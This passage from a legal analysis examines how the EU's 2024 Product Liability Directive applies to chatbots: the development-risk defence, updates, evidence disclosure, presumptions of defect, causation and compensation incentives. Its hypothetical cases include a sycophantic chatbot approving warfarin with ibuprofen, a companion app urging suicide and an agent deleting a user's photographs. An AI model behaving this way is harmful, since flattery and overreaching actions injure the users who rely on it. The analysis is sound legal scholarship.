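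The judges counted only knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation. They did not define "accessible" and left national courts to resolve the difficulties. Their adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with the same study by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could reasonably have missed the second one in 1997. Izquierdo Grau thinks that machine translation and AI have made such ignorance harder to excuse. A company that sells language models would find it especially hard to cite a language barrier, since such models can translate.

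### Whether a known tendency is enough

The main dispute is over what must have been undiscoverable for the defence to succeed. The company will argue that although everybody knows models hallucinate, nobody could have known that this one would approve taking warfarin with ibuprofen in this conversation. The claimant will argue that the known tendency to hallucinate is enough to defeat the defence.

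Izquierdo Grau takes the claimant's side, arguing that unpredictability is a risk of every product that incorporates AI, so it cannot be an unknown risk. He cites Borghetti, Machnikowski and a 2019 report by an EU expert group for similar views. On the other side, he quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who wrote in 2020 that the defence, although its requirements are very high, would probably play a key role for automated vehicles, especially if learning algorithms turned out to be inadequate.

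Izquierdo Grau wants legislators to remove the defence for AI, or courts to interpret it very restrictively, because victims might otherwise get no compensation. This was reasonable to propose while the Commission's 2022 draft was being debated, but legislators then kept the defence for products in general, including software, so courts can interpret it narrowly but can't abolish it for chatbots.

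The wording gives claimants a better argument. The defence in Article 11(1)(e) applies only if "the defectiveness" was undiscoverable, and a defect is a lack of safety, not a single event. If the court found the chatbot defective because it sometimes approves a well-known dangerous combination, the company has to prove that nobody could have discovered this tendency. It doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted the man's particular conversation. If that mattered, a bottler could escape liability because it couldn't know in advance which bottle would explode, and the defence would excuse almost every rare failure.

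National courts reached this result under the 1985 Directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), England's High Court held a blood service liable to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The service knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags did, and the judge held that the defence no longer applies once the risk is known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. The argument is even stronger for software, because all users of a chatbot share the same model. The company can learn about every copy by testing one, whereas the blood service would have had to test every bag.

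Such tests can find quite rare errors. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer 3% of the time, asking the warfarin question 100 times has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If it gives that answer once in 100,000 attempts, a 95% chance requires about 300,000 attempts, which can be automated. Article 11(1)(e) does not mention cost, so the company can't easily object that the tests would have been too expensive.

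The company's argument is stronger when the trigger is obscure. Automated tests could cover the 2 million or so possible pairs of 2,000 medicines, but there are 1.3 billion combinations of three. The company often won't need the defence for an error in one of those combinations, because the public may not be entitled to expect a chatbot to get them all right. The defence matters most when the behaviour is intolerable but almost impossible to trigger, for example if a chatbot encourages suicide only after a sequence of messages that no tester would have thought of. A court might accept the defence if it asks about that specific failure, but would reject it if it asks about the general tendency, since researchers already know that safeguards can fail in unexpected ways.

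The company has more reason to raise the defence under the behaviour reading of "defect", because the claimant can prove a defect without any evidence about what experts knew. Under the comparison reading, a claimant who has proved that a known safer design was available has usually also shown that others knew of the danger.

### Known, new and secret behaviours

Sycophancy is a known behaviour. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before the GPT-4o update, and tests for it existed. If a company releases a sycophantic chatbot in 2027, the defence will probably fail on either view, because an ordinary test would have revealed the specific failure.

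Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027. In June 2028, researchers report that if users switch languages mid-conversation, the model's answers stop taking into account the medicines they said they take. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered this earlier, even if nobody did. Bilingual families switch languages every day and a tester could easily have tried it, so the defence would probably fail.

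The result could be different if the researchers could find the failure only with a technique they invented in 2028 for inspecting the inside of a model. If someone was injured in 2027, a court that asks about the specific failure would probably accept the defence, but one that asks about the general tendency might reject it, because experts already knew in 2027 that models lose track of facts in long conversations. The outcome can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the defect. The court should use the same description it used to find the product defective. Otherwise, it could hold the company liable for one fault but ask whether the company could have discovered another.

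Suppose instead that the company's own safety team found the problem before release and never published it. The company might argue that recital 52 makes its actual knowledge irrelevant, and that an unpublished result is not accessible knowledge. This is a bad argument. The legislators excluded actual knowledge so that companies could not benefit from their own ignorance, and the team's result shows that the defect was discoverable with the methods of the time. (The man in Munich would first have to learn of the internal test, which depends on the rules on disclosure.)

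A competitor's secret finding is harder to use against the defendant, who had no access to it. But if the competitor used published methods, the defendant could have applied them to its own model. The defence has a real chance only if the methods were also secret.

### Defects that are known but not yet fixable

The defence does not protect a company that knows about a defect but cannot remove it, because Article 11(1)(e) excuses only defects that nobody could discover. The blood service was liable even though it had no test for the virus in individual bags.

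DeepSeek's statement to the Italian authority that current technology cannot prevent hallucinations entirely would therefore weaken its development-risk defence, because it shows that the company knew of the problem. Mathematical proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable may help a company argue that its chatbot isn't defective, particularly under the comparison reading if no safer design exists. Once a court has found a defect, however, these proofs are also evidence against the defence.

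Liability without fault makes a company pay for injuries caused by its chatbot's dangerous behaviour, even if it did everything possible to fix that behaviour. This may seem harsh, but the company could still have made the chatbot decline certain questions or delayed the release, and it decided that the product was worth selling anyway.

### Why the company has to keep watching for new findings

Under the 1985 Directive, only knowledge from the time the product went into circulation counted. The new defence also takes into account knowledge from "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can always update it, so it keeps control until it retires the chatbot. In the language-switching example, the company could not use the defence against a claim by someone injured in September 2028, three months after the researchers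 published, however advanced their technique was.

The defence is awkwardly worded, because it refers to the time of release "or" the period of control. The mention of control supports using the longer period, because it would achieve nothing if a company could choose the release date instead. People knew least at release, so that date would always suit the company at least as well. Recital 52 also supports the longer period, because it mentions only the period of control.

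EU lawmakers did not say when the period ends for a particular injury. On a literal reading, a discovery in June 2028 would defeat the defence even for someone injured that March, because the company still controlled the chatbot in June. A court would probably end the period at the date of the injury, since no company can prevent an injury with knowledge that does not exist yet.

### Defects that appear after release

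The separate defence in Article 11(1)(c), that the defect probably arose after release, helps a toaster's maker when a repair shop has damaged the wiring. Article 11(2) in the European Parliament and Council's text removes this defence when the defect is due to any of the following, provided it is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
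- a substantial modification

Suppose the chatbot correctly warned against taking warfarin with ibuprofen in January 2027, and an update in May made it approve the combination. The company can't escape liability by proving that the January version was safe. The European Law Institute notes that the same usually applies to a system that becomes dangerous by learning after release.

A company can also be liable for failing to supply an update. Suppose that in 2029 researchers discover that a common antihistamine is dangerous with warfarin, but a chatbot released in 2027 still tells users that the two are safe together. That answer was not a defect in 2027, because nobody knew about the interaction, but by 2029 the public may well be entitled to a better answer. The company can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after release, because it controls the chatbot and did not supply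 the update. The development-risk defence would also fail once the discovery was accessible.

In recital 51, the legislators discussed missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, but Article 11(2) covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". The legislators also stated that the Directive does not oblige companies to supply updates. A claimant must therefore still prove that the outdated chatbot was defective, and under Article 7(3) the existence of a better version elsewhere would not be enough on its own to prove this. The Directive sets no deadline for the company to react to a discovery. If the man asked his question the day after researchers published their discovery, a court could find that the public was not yet entitled to expect a correct answer.

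A company can use the development-risk defence if an update introduces a defect that nobody could have discovered, because Article 11(2) doesn't limit that defence. The company must prove its case under the strict standard in recital 52.

### Chatbots released before 9 December 2026

Companies will keep retraining chatbots that fall under the 1985 Directive, so it matters at what point a retrained chatbot becomes a new product.

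The answer depends on whether the change is a substantial modification. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as a new one when it is made available again. Under recital 40, the same principle applies to updates and to an AI system's continuous learning, starting from the date the modification is actually made. If a maker releases a chatbot in October 2026 and substantially modifies it in March 2027, the new rules should therefore apply to it from March.

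No article expressly applies this to the start date. Article 17 expressly restarts only the ten-year period after which claims expire. A company could also point out that "placing on the market" means a product's *first* supply in the Union, which for this chatbot was in October. That argument is hard to reconcile with recital 39, under which the modified chatbot is a new product, but the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

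If a product safety law has its own test of substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise the test in Article 4(18) applies, as it does to firms that fine-tune another company's model. The table applies the Article 4(18) test to a chatbot released in October 2026.

| Change in 2027 | New performance, purpose or type? | New or greater hazard? | Likely law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster replies and a new layout | Hardly | No | 1985 Directive |
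| Retraining that only makes answers safer | Perhaps | No | 1985 Directive |
| Retraining that accidentally makes it sycophantic | Arguably | Yes | Unclear |
| A new ability to order medicines by itself | Yes | Yes | 2024 Directive, if unforeseen |
| A relaunch as a health adviser | Yes | Yes | 2024 Directive, if unforeseen |

The condition that the company did not foresee the change in its initial risk assessment could be a loophole. A company might write in that assessment that it expects to retrain the chatbot and add new abilities, and then argue that it foresaw everything. A court should treat a change, such as letting the chatbot order medicines, as foreseen only if the company examined its risks in the assessment.

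If the company replaces the old model with a newly trained one, the claimant may not need this test. A model is software, so he can argue that the new model is a separate product that the company first supplied in 2027. The company would reply that the product is the app, available since 2026, and that the model is only a component. The claimant's argument is strongest if the company also sells the new model separately to developers. Companies replace their models often, so within a few years this dispute will probably matter only for old models still in use.

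Someone injured by an update that is not a substantial modification could lose their claim under the 1985 Directive. That Directive has no equivalent of Article 11(2), so the company could argue that it is not liable because its own update caused the defect after the chatbot went into circulation.

If the update is a substantial modification, the claimant may also be able to sue over a flaw that predates it. Suppose an update in March 2027 let the chatbot order medicines, but the chatbot had given the wrong answer about warfarin since its release. The exemption for unaffected parts protects only those who modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control, so the chatbot's own maker can't use it. If the update makes the whole chatbot a new product, the new rules should cover the wrong answer too.

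Late national laws may complicate the start date further. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that under Slovenia's draft, the new rules would cover only products that reach the market after the national law takes effect. If the law takes effect in March 2027, a chatbot released in January 2027 would stay under Slovenia's old rules. Bulgaria's draft avoids this gap by applying retroactively to products released after 8 December 2026.

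### Countries without the defence

Someone injured by an undiscoverable defect could get compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Finland has long excluded the defence, and according to CMS (2026), the draft law its working group published in February would keep that exclusion. Covington (2026) listed nine states that had chosen to keep the defence by August: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Austria's October draft also keeps it.

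Some of these countries make exceptions for particular products. Reed Smith notes that Germany excludes genetic engineering products from the defence and that Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Under the 1985 Directive, Spain excluded medicines and food from the defence. None of these exceptions would normally help a chatbot user.

Article 18 lets Finland keep its general exclusion because the exclusion already exists, provided Finland notifies the Commission of the text by 9 December 2026. Other countries can't introduce the same general exclusion, because a new exception must cover only specific categories of products, serve a public interest such as public health, and be proportionate. A government introducing one must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

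A member state could probably use this procedure to exclude the defence for companion chatbots aimed at children. All software would be much harder to justify as a specific category. The Commission's 2022 proposal did not include this option, which the Council added in 2023. Izquierdo Grau considered the option essential for AI but warned that victims in different countries might receive unequal treatment. For well-documented behaviours such as hallucination and sycophancy, the difference between Finland and Germany should be small, because the defence would probably fail in Germany anyway.

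## Proving defect and causation

The man in Munich has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his bleeding ulcer, while the company has to prove its own defences. Most of the evidence about the chatbot is on the company's servers, so the Directive gives him access to some of it. The Directive also lets him rely on rebuttable presumptions, which are facts a court must assume once certain conditions are met, unless the company disproves them.

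### Getting evidence from the company

Under Article 9(1) of the Product Liability Directive, a defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The man doesn't have to show that he will probably win. A copy of the conversation, a receipt for the ibuprofen and the hospital's report should be enough.

A claimant who has no copy of the conversation may be able to get one before suing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month, and a chat history tied to someone's account is personal data. The Regulation does not cover dead people's data, so a widow can't use it to find out what a chatbot told her husband. German heirs have an alternative, because the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that a dead girl's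 parents had inherited her contract with Facebook and could read her messages.

Once the man has sued, he can ask for much more.

| Evidence | What it could help to prove | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of his conversation, with the model version and settings | What the chatbot wrote | The company has deleted them |
| Safety tests on questions about medicines | How often that version gave dangerous answers | Trade secrets |
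| Records of changes to training | That a safer version was feasible | Trade secrets |
| Reports of similar incidents | A tendency, and the injuries it typically causes | Other users' privacy |
| The company's written safety framework | Who was responsible for the risk | Too general to be relevant |

The framework in the last row comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in their frameworks. That description will rarely prove a defect, but the man's lawyer could use it to identify which team is likely to have the test results.

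Under recital 42 in the Council of the EU's text, courts should prevent "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information, so a request for everything the company knows about safety would probably be too broad. A request for all tests of one version of the model on questions about painkillers and blood thinners has a much better chance, although national law decides how specific it must be.

Article 9 applies only to evidence the defendant has. If the man sues only the maker of a health app, it may truthfully reply that the model's developer has all the test results. Access to evidence from third parties depends on national law, so he would do better to sue the developer as well.

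A court can order a company to disclose evidence that contains trade secrets, but it has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the man's interest in proving his case. It can also restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing. Under the German draft, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, the court may limit access to a few reliable people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. They must keep the information confidential even after the case ends, so the man could use damaging test results in court but could not give them to a journalist.

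The company can also request evidence from him under Article 9(2) if it shows why it needs that evidence. It might ask for earlier messages in which he mentioned taking ibuprofen. Someone who claims that a chatbot made them psychotic may have to disclose medical records and months of private conversations, which could deter people with good claims.

### Documents the company has to write

The most useful document for the man may be one that doesn't exist yet, such as a count of how often the model version he used approved taking warfarin with ibuprofen in real conversations. Under recital 42, he can request new documents that the defendant creates by "compiling or classifying the available evidence", so the company might have to produce this count from its logs. It probably would not have to run a new experiment, because that would generate evidence instead of compiling it.

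Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order such documents. Finland's, as Covington describes it, lets courts order only how a party presents existing evidence.

The Finnish Ministry of Justice (2026) published a working group's proposal in February that would let a court order a party to present complex evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. The working group accepted that this may sometimes require the party to compile a new document from existing material. The claimant would have to explain why he needs it and what he would count as understandable, and the court would normally judge understandability from the point of view of an average consumer. The court would refuse the request if the cost and effort were out of proportion to the benefit.

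Under the proposal, Finnish courts could not fine a company or send a bailiff if it ignored an order to make its evidence understandable, although they could treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against it. The presumption of defect might not help either, because it applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9(1), whereas the duty to make evidence understandable comes from Article 9(6). A company that hands over ten million lines of raw logs could argue that it has disclosed everything and that the presumption therefore does not apply.

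### When the company refuses

If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume the chatbot was defective. The European Law Institute describes this as a sanction for disobeying a court order, so the company could probably first dispute whether the request was proportionate.

The presumption doesn't apply if the evidence never existed. A company that ran no tests on drug interactions has no results to disclose. Its failure to test doesn't prove a defect either, because liability doesn't depend on fault. The man would therefore need other evidence, such as tests by outside researchers. These rules may discourage companies from testing.

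Mikkelsen, Petri and Bak (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, consider the change in the claimant's position on evidence the most far-reaching in the Danish bill. According to A&O Shearman's *update on product liability law*, Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, expected significant extra burdens for manufacturers, partly because of the stricter rules on evidence.

The man in Munich will probably get some documents and have to argue about what they prove. Other presumptions may then help him.

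### Breach of a safety requirement in the AI Act

Article 10(2)(b) requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage they suffered. Showing that the company broke a copyright rule would therefore not help a claimant with an ulcer.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is the closest match for sycophancy. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The man could argue that praising him for ignoring his doctor did this. The ban applies even if distorting behaviour was not the technique's objective, and under the Act's recitals the company need not have intended the harm.

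The company would reply that the chatbot's flattery was not purposeful. OpenAI, for example, had not intended its GPT-4o update to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. This reply is probably right if the flattery was an accident of training that the company corrected within days. It would be less convincing if internal documents showed that the company had measured the flattery, seen that it kept vulnerable users talking and decided to leave it in place. A court may also hesitate to find a breach because this ban carries the Act's highest fines.

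The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, are easier to recognise as safety requirements, but they don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas and to August 2028 for others. The eight areas include recruitment and education, but they don't cover a general chatbot that answers a question about back pain. The August 2028 group is mainly AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

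Medical device law already applies, and it may help some claimants more than the AI Act does. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. An app sold for this purpose must therefore meet the safety requirements for such devices. The maker of a general chatbot would reply that it never intended the chatbot for medical use, but that would be hard to argue if its advertising calls the chatbot a health companion.

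The AI Act's **duties for general-purpose models** have applied to new models since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and safety. A claimant could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people creates such a risk if it gives dangerous medical advice. The company would answer that the duty protects society from large-scale harm rather than individual patients from single bad answers, and that it applies to the model, not the chatbot. The company's argument seems slightly stronger than the claimant's in the warfarin case, but it would be weaker if a model encouraged the delusions of thousands of users. Breaching the Code of Practice isn't enough by itself, because the Code is voluntary.

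A regulator's finding would make any of these breaches easier to prove. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by AI agents, but a breach of rules on cyberattacks would be little evidence of a breach involving medical advice.

### Does the General Product Safety Regulation cover chatbots?

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe. If it covers chatbots, it could fill the gap left by the AI Act. Recital 46 of the Directive lists the Regulation as a source of the safety requirements whose breach leads to a presumption of defect.

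The Finnish lawyers Laasonen and Järvinen (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety* that the Regulation applies to nearly all physical and digital consumer products, including software and apps. The Regulation's text partly supports this view, because it requires companies to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. The recitals of the AI Act also describe the Regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

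However, the Regulation defines a product as an "item" and doesn't mention software. The EU's legislators added software when they redefined "product" in the 2024 Directive, so a company can argue that they would have done the same in the Regulation, adopted only a year earlier, if they had wanted it to cover software. But "item" could still include software, since the Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible". The phrase "AI systems related to products" is also ambiguous, as it may refer only to software inside a toy or an appliance.

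The broader reading is more persuasive, since few people would expect the law to require toasters to be safe but not companion apps for children. But it would not help the man in Munich much, because to prove that the company breached the general duty to sell only safe products, he would have to show that the chatbot was unsafe, which is close to what he has to prove anyway. He would gain more from proving a specific breach. For instance, the company may not have carried out the internal risk analysis that the Regulation requires of manufacturers.

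Some breaches of paperwork duties can count as relevant breaches, although the company would object that a missing document never injured anyone. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, and missing logs do not injure anyone either.

### Is any answer an obvious malfunction?

The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The legislators thought it pointless to make someone injured by an exploding bottle prove a defect that is "undisputed".

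A company will dispute almost any claim about a chatbot's answer, but it cannot avoid the presumption just by disagreeing. The European Law Institute suggests a better test, under which the presumption will help where people can clearly distinguish proper from improper operation. To apply it, a court needs some understanding of what the product should never do.

AI agents provide the clearest cases of malfunction. If someone asks an agent to sort her holiday photographs into folders and it deletes them all, nobody needs an expert to see that it malfunctioned. Among chatbots, the best candidate is a companion app that urges a lonely user to kill himself, since no ordinary use of such an app calls for encouraging suicide. The company might argue that the software worked normally because it produced fluent text that fitted the conversation, but a product can malfunction even when its mechanism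 runs smoothly.

The warfarin answer is harder to classify. A pharmacist would recognise the mistake at once, but most people would not. If "obvious" means obvious to an ordinary observer, the man cannot use this presumption. If it means obvious to anyone with the relevant training, he probably can, and so could many other people injured by wrong medical answers. The first meaning is narrower and fits the bottle example better. It also prevents the presumption from applying to every answer that an expert would reject, including the missed skin cancer.

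The presumption will seldom help a user who deliberately tricked the chatbot, because recital 46 limits foreseeable misuse to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

### When proof is excessively difficult

If none of these presumptions applies, the man can rely on Article 10(4). The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, even after disclosure, he faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely.

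Recital 48 lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case too complex to prove. Under the recital, a claimant should give arguments for why the case is difficult to prove, but need not prove that it is. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. The company can contest all of this, including whether the difficulties exist.

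How much Article 10(4) helps a claimant depends on the standard of proof the national court would otherwise apply. German judges must be convinced that a fact is true, with a degree of certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt. In Finland, as Laasonen and Järvinen report, evidence is often sufficient if it clearly exceeds a probability of 50%. The Directive doesn't define "likely", the standard in Article 10(4). If it means more likely than not, the article lowers the threshold a great deal in Germany but only slightly in Finland.

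This could be decisive under the comparison reading. Suppose the company's documents show that it tested an automatic check of drug names, but don't show how well the check worked. The man's expert thinks the check would probably have prevented most dangerous answers at little cost, but can't be certain without retraining the model. A German court might reject this evidence as insufficient proof of a safer design, but could accept that it shows a defect is likely.

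Under the behaviour reading, the man needs Article 10(4) less, because the conversation is his main evidence. The presumption is also limited, because how safe the public may expect a chatbot to be is a legal judgment, and a judge who is unsure about it doesn't lack evidence. In recital 46, the legislators called these presumptions "presumptions of fact". The presumptions can therefore establish an error rate or the feasibility of a filter, but a court would probably still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

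The company can rebut any of the presumptions. It might present tests in which the same version rejected the combination 100,000 times in a row. It would then have to explain why the man received a different answer.

### From the answer to the injury

In the warfarin case, a defect does not establish liability if the man would have been injured anyway. Causation depends on whether the chatbot's answer led him to take the ibuprofen and whether the ibuprofen caused the ulcer to bleed.

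The time of the conversation is useful evidence of whether the model's answer influenced the claimant. If he asked at nine and bought the ibuprofen tablets at ten, it probably did. If he had already been taking ibuprofen for a week, the company will say he only wanted reassurance, but he could still argue that a correct answer would have made him stop.

The second question is medical. People on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking ibuprofen. If ibuprofen multiplies the risk by R, the share of bleeding among people who combine the drugs that is due to ibuprofen is

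(R − 1) / R

If ibuprofen triples the risk, about two thirds of such cases would be due to ibuprofen. A 67% probability of causation might satisfy a Finnish court but normally wouldn't convince a German one.

Article 10(3) can solve this problem because it requires the court to presume causation once the man has established a defect, if his damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Bleeding is the typical result of wrongly approving these two drugs together. The company would then have to disprove the link, and the one-in-three chance that he would have bled anyway should not be enough.

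The presumption is less helpful for psychosis. Under recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. Bergson and colleagues found few such cases and could not establish causation. A claimant would have to argue from the content of the conversation instead. If a chatbot spends weeks confirming that a man's neighbours are spying on him, a worsening of that delusion is the kind of damage one would expect.

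### When the user makes the final decision

Chatbots usually injure people by influencing their decisions. The man swallowed the tablets himself, and a person who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot also acts on their own decision. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" and concludes that the Directive leaves them to national law. In a suicide case, real-world bullying or an earlier illness may also have contributed to the death.

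German and French courts would probably approach this differently. A German court first asks whether the death would have happened without the defect. It then excludes wholly improbable consequences and considers whether the rule that makes the defendant liable is meant to protect against this kind of harm. The victim's own decision does not necessarily break the causal link. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice held that a doctor who had wrongly removed a girl's only kidney was also liable to her mother, who had donated one of her own. The mother acted freely, but the doctor's mistake had given her an understandable reason to donate.

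The man in Munich has an easier case than that mother, because the chatbot told him he could do the thing that injured him. A widow would have more difficulty. She could rely on the kidney case to argue that a decision prompted by the defect does not excuse the company. But she would still have to convince the judge that her husband would have lived if the chatbot had responded safely, which may be impossible to know if he was severely depressed.

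French law allows a more flexible method of proof, in which courts may infer causation from serious, specific and consistent indications. In the 2017 *Sanofi Pasteur* case, a man with no family history of multiple sclerosis had developed the disease soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer both a defect and causation from such evidence, but did not allow a rule requiring them to infer causation whenever certain facts are present. A French widow could point to the timing of the messages, her husband's previous good health and his use of the chatbot's phrases in a farewell letter.

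French courts also compensate people for the loss of a chance, particularly in medical cases. If a proper response would have given the husband a 40% chance of surviving, a French judge could award 40% of the damages. A German judge, who would normally award either full damages or none, would award nothing. It isn't clear whether French courts can apply this approach to claims under the Directive, because its closed list of damage includes death but not the loss of a chance to live.

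The European Law Institute notes, citing *Sanofi Pasteur*, that national concepts of causation must not undermine the effectiveness of the Directive's system of liability. The Court of Justice would probably reject a rule that a user's own decision always breaks the causal link, because hardly anyone injured by a chatbot's advice could then recover compensation. Article 10(4) can also help claimants in both countries, because those who face excessive difficulties in proving causation need only show that the defect is a likely cause.

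### Whose mistakes reduce the compensation

Even if the company is liable, Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The leaflet in the ibuprofen box warns people who take blood thinners. If the man threw it away unread, a court might reduce his compensation. The reduction should be smaller if the chatbot had assured him that the warning didn't apply to him, because his main fault was then believing the defective product.

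Under Article 13(1), the company must pay the man in full even if other people's mistakes contributed to his injury, such as the pharmacist selling the ibuprofen without asking about other medicines or a doctor missing the first signs of bleeding. The company may then seek a contribution from them under national law.

This rule is especially important for children. After a teenager's suicide, the company may say that the parents should have checked their son's phone. The parents are third parties to the son's claim. Article 13(2) counts the fault of people for whom the injured person is responsible, but a child is not responsible for his parents. The company could at most try to recover some of the money from them, if national law allows it. The parents' own fault may count, however, in claims they bring for their own losses, where national law recognises such claims.

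It is harder to say whether a suicide itself counts as fault. Under national law, a young child or someone whose illness has taken away their capacity to decide will often not be at fault. If an adult could still decide, a court might reduce the compensation, even to zero. The best argument against a reduction is that the companion app is defective in such a case because it pushes people in a crisis towards self-harm. If self-harm cancelled the claim, this defect would hardly ever lead to compensation.

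### A conversation that cannot be repeated

All of this assumes that the man can prove what the chatbot wrote. Suppose he asks the same question after leaving hospital, and the chatbot warns him against the combination. The company repeats the question 1,000 times and gets the same warning every time.

That result is only weak evidence that the man is lying. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, it still has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of giving 1,000 safe answers in a row. The test does suggest that dangerous answers are rare, which helps the company under the comparison reading.

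A court can find that an event happened even if it can't be repeated, such as a bottle exploding. The company's logs are the best evidence, and a copy the claimant exported from his account is nearly as good. A screenshot is easier to forge, but if the company has the logs and fails to produce them, the court must presume a defect.

Experts could also examine a disputed answer without having the chatbot write it again. The company could feed the conversation into the same version of the model and calculate how likely each part of the answer was. Any particular long answer is very improbable, so the expert would compare the result with results for other answers by the same model. If the disputed answer looks typical, the model could well have written it, but if it contains passages the model would almost never produce, the man may have altered it. The comparison could not prove authorship,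 because he might have asked another copy of the model to write the text.

The method works only if the company has kept the old version and knows what else was in the model's input, such as its standing instructions, stored notes about the user and any retrieved web pages. It is uncertain whether a court can require the company to provide access to an old version. Requiring it to hand over the weights would probably be disproportionate, but letting an expert test the model on the company's servers would be much less intrusive.

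Proof is hardest when no record survives, for example because the man deleted the chat and the company erased its copy on its usual schedule before it heard of the injury. The presumption for non-disclosure doesn't apply, since the company no longer has the evidence. The presumption for missing logs applies only if a law required the product to be able to keep them. The AI Act's logging duty covers only high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. If the company instead deleted its copy after he complained, national rules on destroying evidence may help him.

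He could still testify, and so could a friend who read the answer over his shoulder. A message to his sister that evening, saying that the chatbot had approved the tablets, would be better evidence. He might also invoke Article 10(4), because it gives technical complexity only as an example of excessive difficulty. But he would have to show that a defect is likely, and his memory of one sentence may not be enough.

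## What each reading would reward in training

If the man in Munich wins, the company behind the chatbot has a reason to train its next model differently. The strength of that reason, and the changes it favours, depend on the test courts adopt for deciding whether a product is defective. These effects can only be inferred from incentives, because no AI company is publicly known to have linked a training decision to the 2024 Directive.

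The closest statement is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it was training its models to follow the document and listed three goals, including maintaining its licence to operate "by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also lists the licence to operate as a goal. OpenAI names no law or training method in either statement of the goal. The 2025 wording may be out of date, because OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

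### What dangerous answers cost the company

A company can estimate its yearly bill for compensation by multiplying five numbers:

expected cost = conversations × rate of dangerous answers × chance of injury × chance of a successful claim × average award

The earlier invented example had 30 million health conversations a year, and one in every 100,000 produced a dangerous answer. One in ten of those answers injured someone, with an average loss of €40,000, so 30 people suffered €1.2 million of harm in total. If one in five of them wins full compensation, the company pays €240,000.

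Suppose an extra round of safety training costs €300,000 and would halve the number of dangerous answers. The company replaces the model after a year. The training would prevent €600,000 of harm but save the company only €120,000. The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

| Assumption | Compensation without the training | Saved by the training | Does it pay for itself? |
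|---|---|---|---|
| One in five injured people wins | €240,000 | €120,000 | No |
| Three in five win | €720,000 | €360,000 | Yes |
| One in five wins, with ten times as many conversations | €2.4 million | €1.2 million | Yes |
| One in five wins, with an average award of €200,000 | €1.2 million | €600,000 | Yes |

The third row matters most for large companies. A training run costs about the same however many people use the model, so the companies with the most users have the strongest reason to pay for one.

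The chance of a successful claim is the hardest number to estimate. Many injured people will never connect a bleeding ulcer with a chatbot, or will have deleted the conversation. But the Directive's rules on evidence should raise the chance, and so should its Article 5(2), which allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights, such as a health insurer that paid the hospital. An insurer with hundreds of similar bills has more data and more reason to sue than one patient.

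The formula leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which add to the cost of dangerous answers. It also leaves out what the company loses if customers dislike the safer model. If 5,000 subscribers paying €240 a year cancelled because the chatbot had become too cautious, the company would lose €1.2 million, five times the compensation it pays in the first row.

### If the Directive does not apply

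Under the exclusion reading, a claim under the Directive has no chance of success, so its expected cost to the company is zero. National negligence law would still reward precautions, but a company with good testing records could win even if its chatbot kept injuring people. Consumer law mainly rewards clearer warnings, as in the Italian cases.

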